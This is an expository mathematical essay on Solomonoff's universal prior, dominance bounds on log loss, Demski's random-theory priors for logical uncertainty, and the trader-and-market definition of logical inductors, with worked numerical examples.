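# Simplicity priors and universal induction for bounded, logically uncertain reasoners

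## Universal prediction and the reasoner it presupposes

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964, and Leonid Levin made it rigorous around 1970. It centers on a prior, the probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any data. Solomonoff's prior assigns some probability to every finite string of 0s and 1s, and more to strings that short computer programs print. A reasoner who predicts from it will do almost as well, on data of any length, as any prediction program could.

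But no program can compute this prior. Its values depend on what every possible program prints, and a reasoner with limited time does not know all of those outputs. It can have a program's full text and still be unsure what the program prints. Newer work assigns probabilities to sentences of logic, including sentences about what programs print, in a way that allows for this uncertainty. The question here is how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds when the prior comes from a reasoner that assigns probabilities this way.

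### Predicting bits and paying for mistakes

A predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and, before each bit, uses the bits so far to give a probability that the next one will be 1. This setting is more general than it may appear, since Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that classification, regression and concept learning can all be recast as predicting the next item of a sequence.

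A measure μ represents all of a predictor's predictions as one function on finite strings. It gives the empty string probability 1 and satisfies μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1) for every string x, where x0 and x1 are x followed by 0 and by 1. For instance, the uniform measure gives every string of length n the probability 2^(−n). The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is μ(x1)/μ(x).

The usual way to score predictions is log loss. If the predictor gave probability p to the bit that occurred, it loses −log2(p) bits. The loss is one bit when p = 1/2, two bits when p = 1/4, zero when p = 1, and infinite when p = 0, meaning the predictor was certain of the wrong bit. The conditional probabilities of the successive bits in a string x multiply to μ(x), the probability that the measure μ gives the whole string, so the total loss on x is −log2 μ(x). On the string 01101, the uniform measure loses 5 bits.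 A measure that treats the bits as independent, each with a 60% chance of being 1, gives the string probability 0.4² × 0.6³ ≈ 0.0346 and loses about 4.85 bits.

### Two definitions of the universal semimeasure

A monotone machine is a computer that reads input bits from left to right, writes output bits as it goes, and never erases what it has written. When the input to such a machine T is an endless sequence of fair coin flips, P_T(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. The input begins with any given string of k bits with probability 2^(−k), so P_T(x) is the sum of 2^(−k) over the input strings that are just long enough to make T print x.

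These numbers need not form a measure. For example, a toy machine might read one bit and, if it is 0, print 0s forever. If the first bit is 1, the machine reads a second. If the second bit is 0, it copies the rest of its input to the output, and if it is 1, it prints a single 1 and then nothing more. The output begins with 1 with probability 3/8, but with 10 and 11 with probability only 1/16 each. The remaining 1/4 is the probability that the machine prints a single 1 and stalls. A function P that allows this shortfall, with P(x) ≥ P(x0) + P(x1) and a value of at most 1 on the empty string, is a semimeasure.

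A universal monotone machine U can imitate every other monotone machine. Its input starts with a code for some machine T, and U then processes the rest of the input as T would. U must therefore be able to detect where the code ends. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a simple way to make this possible, which is to put the length of T's description in front of it, and in front of that a row of 1s, one for each digit of the length, followed by a 0. With ordinary binary numerals, the five-bit description 10110 becomes 111 0 101 10110. Codes that mark their own end in this way are called self-delimiting.

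The universal semimeasure M(x) is the probability that U prints an output beginning with x when its input bits are chosen by coin flips.

The second definition starts from hypotheses instead of programs. List all the semimeasures ν₁, ν₂, … that a program can approximate from below (more on this condition shortly), give each a positive weight wᵢ with the weights summing to at most 1, and average:

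M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …

This is a Bayesian mixture over every hypothesis of the kind, and it is equivalent to the output distribution of U when its input is coin flips. Every input on which U prints anything consists of a code for some machine Tᵢ followed by an input for Tᵢ. If we group these inputs by code, the group for Tᵢ contributes 2^(−ℓᵢ) times the probability that Tᵢ prints x from coin flips, where ℓᵢ is the length of the code. So M is a mixture with weights 2^(−ℓᵢ), which sum to at most 1 because the codes are self-delimiting. The mixture includes every hypothesis because every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below is the output distribution of some monotone machine.

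Textbooks had long treated the two constructions as equivalent up to a constant factor. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved more: leaving aside the value at the empty string, the two define exactly the same class of functions. For the direction not shown above, they start from any mixture whose weights a program can approximate from below and build a universal machine in which the codes for hypothesis i have total probability wᵢ. (The class of semimeasures with the dominance property defined below is strictly larger.)

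The weights introduce a notion of simplicity. The prefix complexity K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting input that makes a fixed universal machine print it. A string of a million 0s has small K, since a loop and the number one million are enough to produce it. Most strings of that length do not have small K, because there are too few short inputs. Fewer than one string in 1,024 has an input more than ten bits shorter than the string. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the prefix complexity K(ν) of a hypothesis ν as that of ν's index in the list. A standard choice of weight is 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

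### Dominance

Dominance makes M a good predictor. P dominates Q if there is a constant C > 0 such that P(x) ≥ C·Q(x) for every finite string x. C may depend on P and Q, but not on x.

M dominates each component νᵢ of its mixture, with constant wᵢ. All the terms in the sum are non-negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them, which gives M(x) ≥ wᵢνᵢ(x). *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the bound in terms of programs, as M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ)·P_T(x) for a machine T with a code of length ℓ.

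For prediction this translates directly into log loss. Suppose P dominates Q with constant C. The extra loss of P over Q on a string x is

−log2 P(x) − (−log2 Q(x)) = log2(Q(x)/P(x)) ≤ log2(1/C).

The length of x does not appear on the right-hand side. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) proves the bound in this form for any mixture, with the rival predictor's weight in place of C.

For a machine with a ten-bit code, C = 1/1024, and log2(1024) = 10. If that machine predicts a million bits with certainty and is right every time, it loses nothing, and M loses at most 10 bits. If the data are noisy and the machine loses 500,000 bits, M loses at most 500,010. M's excess loss averages at most 0.01 bits per prediction over a thousand predictions and 0.00001 over a million.

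The ten bits are a cap on M's total extra loss, and the inequality does not determine when that loss occurs. M could lose a little at a time at the start, or all ten bits in round 900,000, if it gives probability 1/1024 to the bit that occurs and the rival gives that bit probability 1. The cap also grows with C. With a code of a thousand bits the cap is a thousand bits, which on a string of length 100 is worse than the 100 bits that coin-flip guessing would lose.

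The constant also depends on the choice of universal machine. Any universal machine can imitate any other by using a fixed code, so the versions of M that they define dominate one another. Sterkenburg rightly rejects the common inference that the choice is therefore harmless. For any given string, two machines can be chosen to make the ratio between its probabilities under them arbitrarily large or small.

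### What a program can do with M

M is lower semicomputable, which means that some program produces estimates of M(x) that never fall and that converge to the true value. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a procedure that runs all inputs on U in parallel and adds 2^(−k) to the estimate each time an input of length k finishes printing x. If after an hour one input of 7 bits and one of 9 bits have finished, then M(x) is at least 1/128 + 1/512 = 5/512. Later results can't lower this bound, but we don't know how much they will raise it, because an input that has printed only part of x may still print the rest or may run forever without doing so.

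A prediction is harder to approximate, because it is the ratio M(x1)/M(x) and the estimates of both parts rise. Suppose the 7-bit input continues x with a 1 and the 9-bit input continues it with a 0. The current estimate for a 1 is 4/5. If the approximating program then finds an 8-bit input that continues x with a 0, the estimate falls to 4/7. If it next finds another 7-bit input that continues x with a 1, the estimate rises to 8/11. The estimates converge, but they rise and fall on the way, and the rate of convergence is unknown. Functions that can be approximated in this way are called limit-computable. Leike and Hutter compare the approximating program to an anytime algorithm, because one can stop it at any time and take the current answer, but without knowing whether that answer is close. They also prove that no program approximates all of M's predictions from below, which places the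 predictions in this weaker class.

M itself is not computable, and Leike and Hutter give a short proof. Suppose a program could compute M. Then it could also compute M's predictions, and a second program could use these to write a sequence that goes against them: wherever M gives a 1 more than probability 1/2, write 0, and otherwise write 1. Each bit of this sequence has probability at most 1/2 by M's lights, so M gives the first t bits at most 2^(−t). But a program wrote the sequence, so the measure that puts all its probability on that one sequence is among the ingredients of M, with some weight w above zero. By dominance, M gives the first t bits at least w, for every t. With w = 1/1024 the two bounds collide at the eleventh bit. (Hilary Putnam used this diagonal construction against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic in 1963.)

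M averages over semimeasures that leak probability, rather than over measures only, because no program can list exactly the machines that never stall. A lower semicomputable measure could not replace M either. Any such measure is computable, since the probabilities of all strings of length n sum to 1 and lower bounds on all the others therefore give an upper bound on each, and no computable measure dominates every computable measure. Rescaling each pair of M's predictions to sum to 1 does produce a measure. It is nowhere smaller than M, so it keeps the dominance, but Leike and Hutter show that it is only limit-computable. Some writers interpret the leak as the chance that the world ends. Sterkenburg objects that a sequence could encode that event like any other, and treats the semimeasure as formally necessary for the class to contain a universal element.

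All the randomness in M comes from the coin flips on the input tape. Each input determines its output, and M(x) adds up the probabilities of the inputs that lead to x, with no uncertainty about where each input leads. A reasoner with M as its actual prior would therefore have to know what every program prints, including which programs at some point stop printing forever.

### Uncertainty about a known program

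Real reasoners can be uncertain about what follows from facts they already have, which is called logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone might be unsure of the output because they didn't see the input, which perhaps came from a coin toss. They might also know both the algorithm and the input but not have worked out the result, for example if the computer calculates whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd. Only this second uncertainty is logical, and it can be resolved by thinking longer, without new observations, while resolving the first requires looking at the coin.

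Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If φ is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, so every sentence implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Then φ must be at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives φ probability 0. The sensible probability for someone who has not done the calculation is 1/10, which violates the requirement in either case. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

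The same assumption underlies how Rathmanner and Hutter relate probability to logic. Probability 1 corresponds to a true sentence, 0 to a false one, and the values in between to sentences "true in some models but false in others". A digit of π does not vary from model to model, so on this scheme a sentence about it can only have probability 0 or 1.

One obvious repair is to apply the law about implications only once somebody has proved the implication. Ian Hacking suggested something like this in 1967, and Paul Christiano in 2014. Garrabrant and colleagues reply that this leaves the main problem unsolved, since one still needs to know what probabilities to assign before the proof is found. In their own approach, the reasoner writes down explicit probabilities each day and revises them as it computes more, which separates what it already believes from what it could still work out.

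### Coherent probabilities on sentences

Even if a limited reasoner cannot obey the laws of probability today, they may still describe where its beliefs ought to end up. To state them for sentences, one first fixes a base theory Γ, the axioms that the reasoner accepts. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers that is strong enough to talk about programs and to prove what a program prints once it has printed it. An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is coherent over Γ if it meets three conditions, which go back to Haim Gaifman (1964):

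- If Γ proves φ, then P(φ) = 1.
- If Γ proves that φ is false, then P(φ) = 0.
- If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ).

It follows that φ and ψ are equally probable if Γ proves them equivalent. In that case, Γ proves that exactly one of φ and "not ψ" holds, so their probabilities sum to 1. The probabilities of ψ and "not ψ" also sum to 1, so P(φ) = P(ψ). It also follows that ψ is at least as probable as φ if Γ proves that φ implies ψ. In that case, ψ is equivalent to "φ, or ψ without φ". These two alternatives exclude each other, so P(ψ) is P(φ) plus the probability of "ψ without φ", which is non-negative.

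By Gaifman's result, a coherent P can also be read as a probability distribution over worlds, where a world is a complete assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent with Γ. P(φ) is then the probability that a world drawn from this distribution makes φ true. Only sentences that Γ can neither prove nor refute can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, because they are true in some worlds and false in others.

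Coherence therefore requires the same omniscience about programs that M does. If PA is consistent, no program can compute a coherent assignment over it. Such a program could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones by checking whether each had probability near 1 or near 0, and by a theorem of computability theory, no program can do that. We can instead require that a bounded reasoner's probabilities converge to a coherent assignment as it keeps thinking.

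### Reading a sequence off sentences

M assigns probabilities to bitstrings and P assigns them to sentences, so before anyone can ask whether one dominates the other, they need a common domain. The device for this is to add new symbols b1, b2, b3, … to the language, none of which occurs in the axioms of Γ. These are fresh predicates, and each stands for one unknown bit: b3 is true if the third bit is 1 and false if it is 0. Every finite string now corresponds to a sentence. The probability of 01101 is the probability that P gives to

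"not b1 and b2 and b3 and not b4 and b5".

If P is coherent, the numbers obtained this way form a measure. For a string x of length n, adding "and not b(n+1)" to the sentence for x gives the sentence for x0, and adding "and b(n+1)" gives the sentence for x1. These two sentences exclude each other, and their disjunction is equivalent to the sentence for x, so their probabilities sum exactly to the probability of that sentence. Under M, the probabilities of x0 and x1 sum to less than that of x.

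A hypothesis about the whole sequence becomes a list of axioms. "The bits alternate, starting with 0" becomes "not b1", "b2", "not b3", "b4" and so on, which a short program can print. A hypothesis may also relate the bits to arithmetic, as in "bit n is 1 exactly when the nth digit of π is odd". A reasoner may be sure of this rule and still unsure of the bit, so a single prediction can combine empirical uncertainty about the rule with logical uncertainty about the digit.

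Since Γ has no axioms about the new symbols, each of these string sentences is consistent with it, and coherence alone barely constrains their probabilities. One coherent choice treats every bit as a separate fair coin. Garrabrant and colleagues explain randomness in a similar way, by tossing a coin for each new symbol to decide whether the symbol or its negation becomes an axiom. A reasoner with these beliefs never learns from the bits. After a million 1s in a row, it still gives the next 1 a probability of 1/2. For the reasoner to learn, P must give some probability to whole lists of axioms like the alternating one, and how much it gives them depends on how the prior was built.

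## Priors from randomly generated theories

One way to spread probability over lists of axioms is to generate theories at random. In *Logical Prior Probability*, Abram Demski (2012) proposed building a theory by drawing sentences one after another. The Demski prior assigns each sentence the probability that it ends up in the theory.

Demski first considered applying M directly. If we number all the sentences and let bit n record whether sentence n is true, we can update M on the sentences we accept and get probabilities for the others. But M doesn't encode the logical relations between sentences, so even after we update on a sentence being true, M still gives some probability to its consequences being false.

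### Drawing sentences and rejecting contradictions

The process needs a generator that draws random sentences and gives every sentence a positive probability. Demski uses a random grammar that picks each piece of syntax, such as "and", "for all" or a predicate symbol, with a fixed probability. The language has infinitely many symbols, so the grammar writes each symbol's number digit by digit, with probability 1/11 for each of the ten digits and for stopping. The number 7 has probability 1/121 and the number 42 has probability 1/1331, so long sentences tend to be rare.

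The theory then grows as follows:

1. Start with the axioms of Γ. (Demski's own version starts with no axioms.)
2. Draw a sentence from the generator.
3. Keep it if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2, and continue forever.

The probability of a sentence under this process differs from its probability under the generator. Suppose a toy generator draws "b1" with probability 0.4, "not b1" with probability 0.4, and "b1 and b2" with probability 0.2. The first draw settles b1, which is true with probability 0.6 because both "b1" and "b1 and b2" imply it.

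If φ is consistent with Γ and is drawn first, the process keeps it, so P(φ) is at least the probability that the generator draws φ first. Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, describes a version with weights proportional to 2^(−length) and says that a good prior should have a lower bound of this kind, since any consistent sentence might turn out to be true.

To show that the prior is coherent, we first check that the process settles every sentence φ with probability 1. Every draw has the same positive chance of being φ, so if φ never contradicts the sentences kept so far, the process eventually draws and keeps it. If φ does contradict them at some point, they imply "not φ". From then on, "not φ" is consistent with everything the process keeps, so it eventually enters the theory instead.

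The three conditions follow from this construction. A sentence that Γ proves never contradicts a set consistent with Γ, so it has probability 1. A sentence that Γ refutes is never added to the theory, so it has probability 0. If Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, no theory contains both, and a theory contains "φ or ψ" exactly when it contains one of them, so the probability of "φ or ψ" is the sum of the probabilities of φ and ψ.

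### Generalizations and frequencies

If a prior gives every consistent sentence a positive probability, then, as Demski concedes, the probability of a universal generalization does not always go to 1 as its instances accumulate. For example, PA proves of each number that it does not encode a proof of "0 = 1" from PA's axioms. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, it does not prove that no number encodes such a proof. The negation of this generalization is therefore consistent with PA and has positive probability, so the generalization has probability less than 1 even though each of its instances has probability 1.

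This conflict also arises for other priors. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) study Gaifman's condition, which requires the probability of a generalization to equal the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer conjunctions of its instances. They show that no probability assignment can satisfy this condition and also give positive probability to every satisfiable sentence. They keep Gaifman's condition and weaken the other requirement, which allows learning in the limit.

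Hahn reports a different objection, from Paul Christiano, about frequencies. Suppose a theory already contains the statement that exactly 90% of 10^100 logically unrelated sentences are true. The process settles these sentences in the order it draws them, making each true or false with equal probability. After about 2 × 10^99 draws, it has used up the 10^99 false ones, and all the rest must be true. Sentences with short names tend to be drawn early, so they have a probability of about 1/2, where 0.9 would seem sensible. Hahn's calculation runs the process with the 90% statement already in the theory, which may give a different answer from conditioning on that statement.

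### Searching longer in each round

No program can run the process as stated, since keeping a sentence requires knowing that no proof of a contradiction exists. Demski approximates it by repeated random sampling (Monte Carlo simulation). Each round starts with an empty list and adds random sentences to it. After each addition in round t, the program spends time t looking for a contradiction and removes the new sentence if it finds one. The round ends when the list contains φ or "not φ". The estimate of P(φ) is the fraction of rounds that ended with φ.

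Early rounds will accept some inconsistent lists. But every inconsistent list has a refutation of some finite length, so the probability of missing a contradiction falls towards zero as t grows. The effect of early errors on the average also shrinks towards zero. If the first 1,000 rounds all gave the wrong answer, they would shift the estimate after a million rounds by at most about 0.001. The Demski prior is therefore limit-computable, like M's predictions.

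Demski hoped that the approximations would also handle logical uncertainty sensibly. If a theorem's proof is too long to find in the time available, the approximation treats the theorem like any unproved sentence, and its probability will tend to rise as instances of it turn out true. He adds that this can't be made precise without further assumptions about the approximation. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that convergence alone doesn't constrain the probabilities at any finite stage, so an approximation could give a theorem arbitrary probabilities until it finds the proof.

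### Comparing random theories with M

A theory settles bits in whatever order its consequences happen to be proved, while the programs that make up M print theirs from left to right. To bridge this difference, Demski defines variants of M whose programs print pairs of a location and a bit, in any order. A program might print (40, 1) and later (40, 0), and the variants differ in how they treat such a conflict:

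- M′₁ uses the first bit printed for each location.
- M′₂ throws out the whole program once it prints conflicting bits.
- M′₃ uses the latest bit, and if a program keeps changing a location forever, it contributes nothing for that location.

Each variant dominates the one before it, and M′₁ dominates M. A program that prints its bits from left to right already fits the format of M′₁. We can reproduce an M′₁ program in M′₂ by wrapping it in a checker that blocks any second bit for the same location. Where M′₂ would throw out a program, we can get the same effect in M′₃ by making the program print conflicting bits for all locations forever. Demski conjectures that the dominance is strict at each step. M′₃ is related to a distribution that Jürgen Schmidhuber showed cannot be approximated, so M′₂ is the more natural counterpart to random theories. An inconsistent theory eventually implies conflicting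 bits, and M′₂ then throws it out.

Dominance in the sense used so far allows a constant factor between two priors. Demski calls this multiplicative dominance and contrasts it with a weaker relation. P exponentially dominates Q if there are constants α > 0 and β > 0 such that, for every finite string x,

P(x) ≥ α·Q(x)^β.

In terms of log loss, this means

loss of P ≤ β·(loss of Q) + log2(1/α).

When β = 1, the condition reduces to ordinary dominance, and P's loss exceeds Q's by at most a constant. When β = 2, P's loss may be twice Q's, however much data there is.

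Demski conjectures that his prior, restricted to sentences about a bit sequence, is exponentially equivalent to M′₂, meaning that each exponentially dominates the other. He sketches an argument for both directions, which he says is too informal to count as a proof. For the first direction, a machine reads random bits as a stream of random sentences and prints every pair that follows from them. M′₂ includes this machine because it includes all machines. The sketch has a gap here, because an endless stream of random sentences will, with probability 1, include a contradiction. M′₂ would then discard the entire run, while Demski's process discards only the offending sentence.

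For the other direction, first-order logic can describe any computation, so a theory can describe a machine together with its input. The description grows linearly with the length of the input. This growth is slow enough for exponential dominance but may be too fast for dominance up to a constant factor, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose that describing the machine takes 20 bits, which contributes a factor of 2^(−20) to the sentence's probability, and that the generator draws the symbol for each input bit with probability 1/4. An input of k bits contributes 2^(−k) to M, while the sentence describing the machine and that input has probability 2^(−20−2k). The sentence's probability is therefore 2^(−20−k) times the input's contribution to M. This ratio is 2^(−30) for an input of 10 bits and 2^(−1020) for an input of 1,000 bits, and it has no positive lower bound that holds for every k.

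How much this matters depends on the data. If a machine with a ten-bit code predicts every bit correctly, M loses at most 10 bits in total, and a prior with α = 2^(−20) and β = 2 loses at most 2 × 10 + 20 = 40, which is negligible over a million predictions. With noisy data, the input that makes the universal machine print the sequence must encode the noise, so it grows with the sequence. In the earlier example of a machine that loses 500,000 bits on a million noisy bits, M loses at most 500,010. The bound for the other prior is then 2 × 500,010 + 20 = 1,000,040 bits, which is worse than the million that coin-flip guessing would lose.

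The calculation does not prove that the Demski prior fails to dominate M, because other theories might make up the difference. Much the same question came up later for priors built from lambda terms, the expressions of a formalism that describes all computation with functions. Once a universal machine has read the code for a machine T, every further coin flip gives T one bit of input and exactly halves the probability. *Turing-complete vs Turing-universal* argues that a prior over lambda terms can't commit to T in this way, because it will go on drawing terms other than the ones that stand for 0 and 1. Each bit of input would then reduce the probability by more than half. The follow-up, *Lambda Calculus Prior*, defines such a prior explicitly and shows why it has the weaker kind of dominance, but offers only intuition for the claim that it lacks the stronger kind.

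Instead, one of the replies there proposes interpreting each lambda term as a semimeasure and mixing these semimeasures with weights that depend on the term's length. This mixture dominates M because the length penalty applies once to each hypothesis and never to the noise. So the multiplicative loss depends on whether the random bits have to pass through an inefficient encoding, not on the choice of formalism alone.

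### Sampling programs instead of sentences

Benya Fallenstein, Demski and Scott Garrabrant changed what the process draws. Their version, the modified Demski prior, draws a random program and treats its output as a list of sentences, which may be infinite. Garrabrant and colleagues define it with a universal machine U whose input bits are coin flips:

1. Start with a theory T that contains the axioms of Γ.
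2. Flip coins to produce an endless input b, and let U(b) be the list of all the sentences that U prints on it.
3. If T and U(b) are consistent together, add the whole of U(b) to T. Otherwise discard all of it.
4. Go back to step 2 with fresh coin flips.

P(φ) is the probability that φ eventually enters T. For each sentence, one program prints just that sentence and another prints just its negation, so by the earlier argument T is complete and consistent with probability 1, and P is therefore coherent. If an input prefix w makes U print only φ, and φ is consistent with Γ, then P(φ) ≥ 2^(−|w|), where |w| is the length of w.

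The same bound holds for entire lists. If the program that prints the alternating axioms from earlier has a 30-bit code, P gives all of them together a probability of at least 2^(−30). When each bit has its own symbol, a first-order sentence can mention only finitely many bits, so a single draw of the original process could not assert the whole pattern. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* identifies the key advance of the modification as giving positive probability to certain computable infinite sequences of sentences.

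In a slightly richer language, the original process could draw the single sentence "every sentence that program R prints is true", but this differs from drawing R's list in the modified process. *Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better than the Original* explains that the original process might first draw "not every sentence that R prints is true" and then have to reject the claim that all of them are. This can happen even if R prints only tautologies, because PA has models with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on, and in such a model R can print a falsehood at a step that no actual run reaches. In the modified process, only sentences that contradict finitely many of R's actual outputs can block R's list, so nothing can block it if those outputs are all tautologies.

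The limiting probability of a tautology is 1 in either case, but the approximations are better. At stage n, the program of Garrabrant and colleagues takes the first n axioms of Γ and draws 2^n inputs of 2^n bits each. It runs U on each input for 2^n steps, then goes through the resulting lists in order and keeps each one in which a bounded checker finds no fault. The estimate for φ is the probability that φ is among the sentences kept.

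The checker rejects a set of sentences if a proof of length at most 2^n shows that the set is inconsistent. It also rejects a set if, for some sentence φ of length at most 2^n, it would reject some subset of the set both with φ added and with "not φ" added. Without this second rule, a set with an undetected contradiction could keep blocking both φ and its negation, so φ would never be settled.

The estimates converge to P for much the same reason as before, which is easiest to see if the ideal process and its approximation use the same coin flips. The ideal process settles φ after finitely many inputs, and every contradiction among those inputs has a finite proof, so from some stage on the checker finds all of them. It never rejects a consistent set, so from then on its decisions on those inputs match the ideal ones. But the method is impractical, because computing the estimate by going through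 every possible outcome of the coin flips takes 16 cases at stage 1, 65,536 at stage 2, and about 1.8 × 10^19 at stage 3.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if some program prints a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, …, and reaches φₙ in time polynomial in n, then the probability of φₙ at stage n tends to 1, even if the proofs grow far too fast for the checker to find them. With 2^n draws, the approximation will almost certainly include this program once n is large. The program's list contains only theorems, so it can fail the check only if the lists kept before it already contain a contradiction, and the checker eventually catches those. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty The Modified Demski Prior is Uniformly Coherent* contains an earlier version of the proof and gives Fallenstein most of the credit for it.

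This answers the complaint that probabilities are arbitrary before a proof arrives, at least for patterns in what is provable. It doesn't cover statistical patterns. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect a reasoner that meets their criterion to give the sensible probability of 1/10 to the claim that a digit of π it can't yet compute is a 7.

### The modified prior dominates M

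For empirical prediction, we take Γ to be PA, add the fresh predicates b1, b2, b3, …, and write P(x) for the probability of the sentence that corresponds to the string x. Demski proved that there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every finite string x,

P(x) ≥ C·M(x).

The proof needs one program, a translator that reads coin flips and passes them to the universal monotone machine that defines M. When that machine prints its nth bit, the translator prints the sentence "bn" if the bit is 1 and "not bn" if it is 0. Let ℓ be the length of the translator's code.

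The probability that the modified process's first input begins with this code is 2^(−ℓ). The rest of the input is still a sequence of fair coin flips, so the simulated machine's output begins with x with probability M(x). The first list therefore contains the right sentence for every bit of x with probability at least 2^(−ℓ)·M(x).

The process always keeps such a list. A monotone machine never erases what it has written, so the list never contains both "bn" and "not bn". The axioms of PA do not mention these symbols. Given any model of PA, we can therefore make each bn true or false as the list requires, without disturbing the arithmetic, and the result is a model of PA and the list together. PA can't refute any of it. Once the list is in T, so in the end is the conjunction that corresponds to x. This gives P(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ)·M(x), and C = 2^(−ℓ) works for every x. ∎

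If the translator's code has 100 bits, P loses at most 100 bits more than M on data of any length. The extra loss from the earlier calculation does not arise, because the translator passes each coin flip to the simulated machine unchanged. The bound is also relevant to the worry in *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* that the prior would fail to learn a coin's bias. M does not dominate P.

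The translator works whether or not the simulated machine stalls. If the machine stalls after printing a single 1, the list contains only "b1", and later draws settle b2 and the rest. P therefore gives continuations the probability that M loses when machines stall, so P can be a measure and still dominate M. The rescaled version of M described earlier is also a limit-computable measure that dominates M, but it assigns probabilities only to strings, whereas P assigns them to every sentence in the language.

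Demski originally stated the theorem for all events, where an event is a set of infinite sequences such as "infinitely many bits are 1". A reply under his post showed that, for two measures, an inequality that holds for every string also holds for every event. The inequality extends to finite unions of non-overlapping string events by addition, and then to all other events by taking limits. The reply also pointed out that M is only a semimeasure, so its values on strings do not determine its values on events, and that the proof left unspecified which extension of M it used.

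The toy machine from the discussion of semimeasures shows the problem. Its output begins with 1 with probability 3/8, and with 10 or 11 with total probability 1/8. For infinite sequences, these are the same event, so the machine's values on strings give that event two different probabilities. According to the reply, the theorem probably holds for many reasonable extensions. It is easy to check for the extension that defines an event's probability as the probability that the universal machine prints an infinite sequence belonging to the event. Whenever the simulated machine prints such a sequence, the translator's list fixes every bit, so the same argument gives the same constant. The bound on log loss uses the inequality for finite strings, which needs no extension of M.

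## Logical inductors and the least probability they give a consistent sentence

The modified Demski prior dominates M, but its approximations have no guarantee about statistical patterns, such as how often a digit of π is a 7. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor as a sequence of probability assignments to logical sentences, one for each day, that no efficient betting strategy can exploit. Although this requirement does not involve simplicity, it implies a positive lower bound on the limiting probability of every sentence that the base theory does not refute, and the bound is higher for sentences with shorter descriptions.

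### Prices, proofs and traders

A market is a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, P₃, …, one for each day. On day n, a share of the sentence φ costs Pₙ(φ) dollars, where Pₙ(φ) is a rational number from 0 to 1. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A reasoner who gives φ a probability of 75% would regard 75 cents as a fair price, so we can read the prices as probabilities.

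A deductive process lists proven theorems over time, as a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem that PA can prove in at most n characters. An assignment of true and false to all sentences is a plausible world on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Such a world may still conflict with PA in a way that only a longer proof would reveal, but every world that conflicts with PA is eventually ruled out.

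A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy uses the prices up to and including day n to determine orders to buy and sell shares at day n's prices. Polynomial time is a convenient choice, and the theory does not depend on it. A stricter limit would give cruder inductors that run faster.

The orders must change continuously with the prices because some sentences refer to the market itself. One such sentence, χ, is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who bought χ below 50 cents and sold it at any other price would profit whatever the price was. A trader whose orders vary continuously can't do this, because at some price between one where it buys and one where it sells, it must do neither.

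A trader's net worth in a plausible world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world. A trader who has sold a share owes $1 if the sentence is true. Suppose a trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents each and sells three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents each. It also sells, at 98 cents, one share of Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The trade costs $3.60 − $0.15 − $0.98 = $2.47. Once the deductive process has proved "1 + 1 = 2", the four shares it bought are worth $4 in every plausible world, and it owes nothing on the three shares of "1 + 1 ≠ 2". Its net worth is then $1.53 in the plausible worlds where Goldbach's conjecture is false, and $0.53 in those where it is true.

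### Exploitation

A trader exploits a market if its net worth, over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor over Γ if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to a deductive process that eventually rules out exactly the worlds inconsistent with Γ.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader that buys one share every day. Suppose the proof arrives on day 100. Until then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, so by day 99 the trader's lowest plausible net worth is −$49.50. From day 100 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so each share is worth $1. The trader's net worth is $50 on day 100 and $500 on day 1,000, and it keeps growing without limit. The trader exploits the market because its plausible net worth has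 no upper limit but never falls below −$49.50.

The same strategy fails against a sentence that Γ neither proves nor refutes, such as the fresh predicate b1. Worlds where the sentence is true and worlds where it is false both remain plausible forever. On day n, the trader's plausible net worth is n/2 dollars in some worlds and −n/2 dollars in others, so it is not bounded below. A logical inductor may therefore leave the price of such a sentence at 50 cents.

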